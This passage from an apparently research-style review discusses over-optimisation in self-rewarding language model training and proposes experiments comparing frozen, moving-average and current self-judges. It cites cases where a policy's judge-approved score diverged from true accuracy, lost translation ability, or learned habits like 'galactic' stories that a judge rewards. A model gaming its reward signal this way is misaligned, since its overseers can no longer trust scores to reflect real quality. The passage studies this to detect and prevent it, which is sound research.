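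Yuan and colleagues' two self-rewarding rounds produced 10,906 pairs in total, less than half that number. The comparison is rough because the learning rate, the penalty, the model's size and the number of passes through each pair all affect how far training moves the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could have come well before 23,000 pairs. Their smallest model started to over-optimise almost immediately.

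A short run can also pass the peak. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's pass rate diverged from accuracy after very little training, and Raj and colleagues' policy had lost its translation ability by step 20. SERPO, however, was still improving when its 45-epoch run ended. The number of rounds is a poor guide to safety because the amount a policy changes in one round can vary greatly with the training settings.

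### What evidence would settle the question

No study discussed so far trains far enough with a frozen self-judge, while measuring both true quality and the policy's distance from its starting model, to show whether the judge stays reliable or only fails later. Researchers could test this by comparing frozen, moving-average and current judges from the same starting model, taking both measurements and repeating each run with several random seeds.

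The runs should continue well past the first peak. Three times the peak distance would be a reasonable target, because on Gao's curve the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. If quality under a frozen judge falls at the same distance as with the current policy as judge, but after more rounds, freezing has only delayed the decline. It has done more than that if the run reaches the target without losing quality.

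The researchers could make the test stricter by fitting the curve to the first half of each run and publishing a prediction for the second half in advance. They should also include open-ended tasks with human ratings, because a judge that stays accurate on mathematics may still come to reward a habit like the "galactic" stories.
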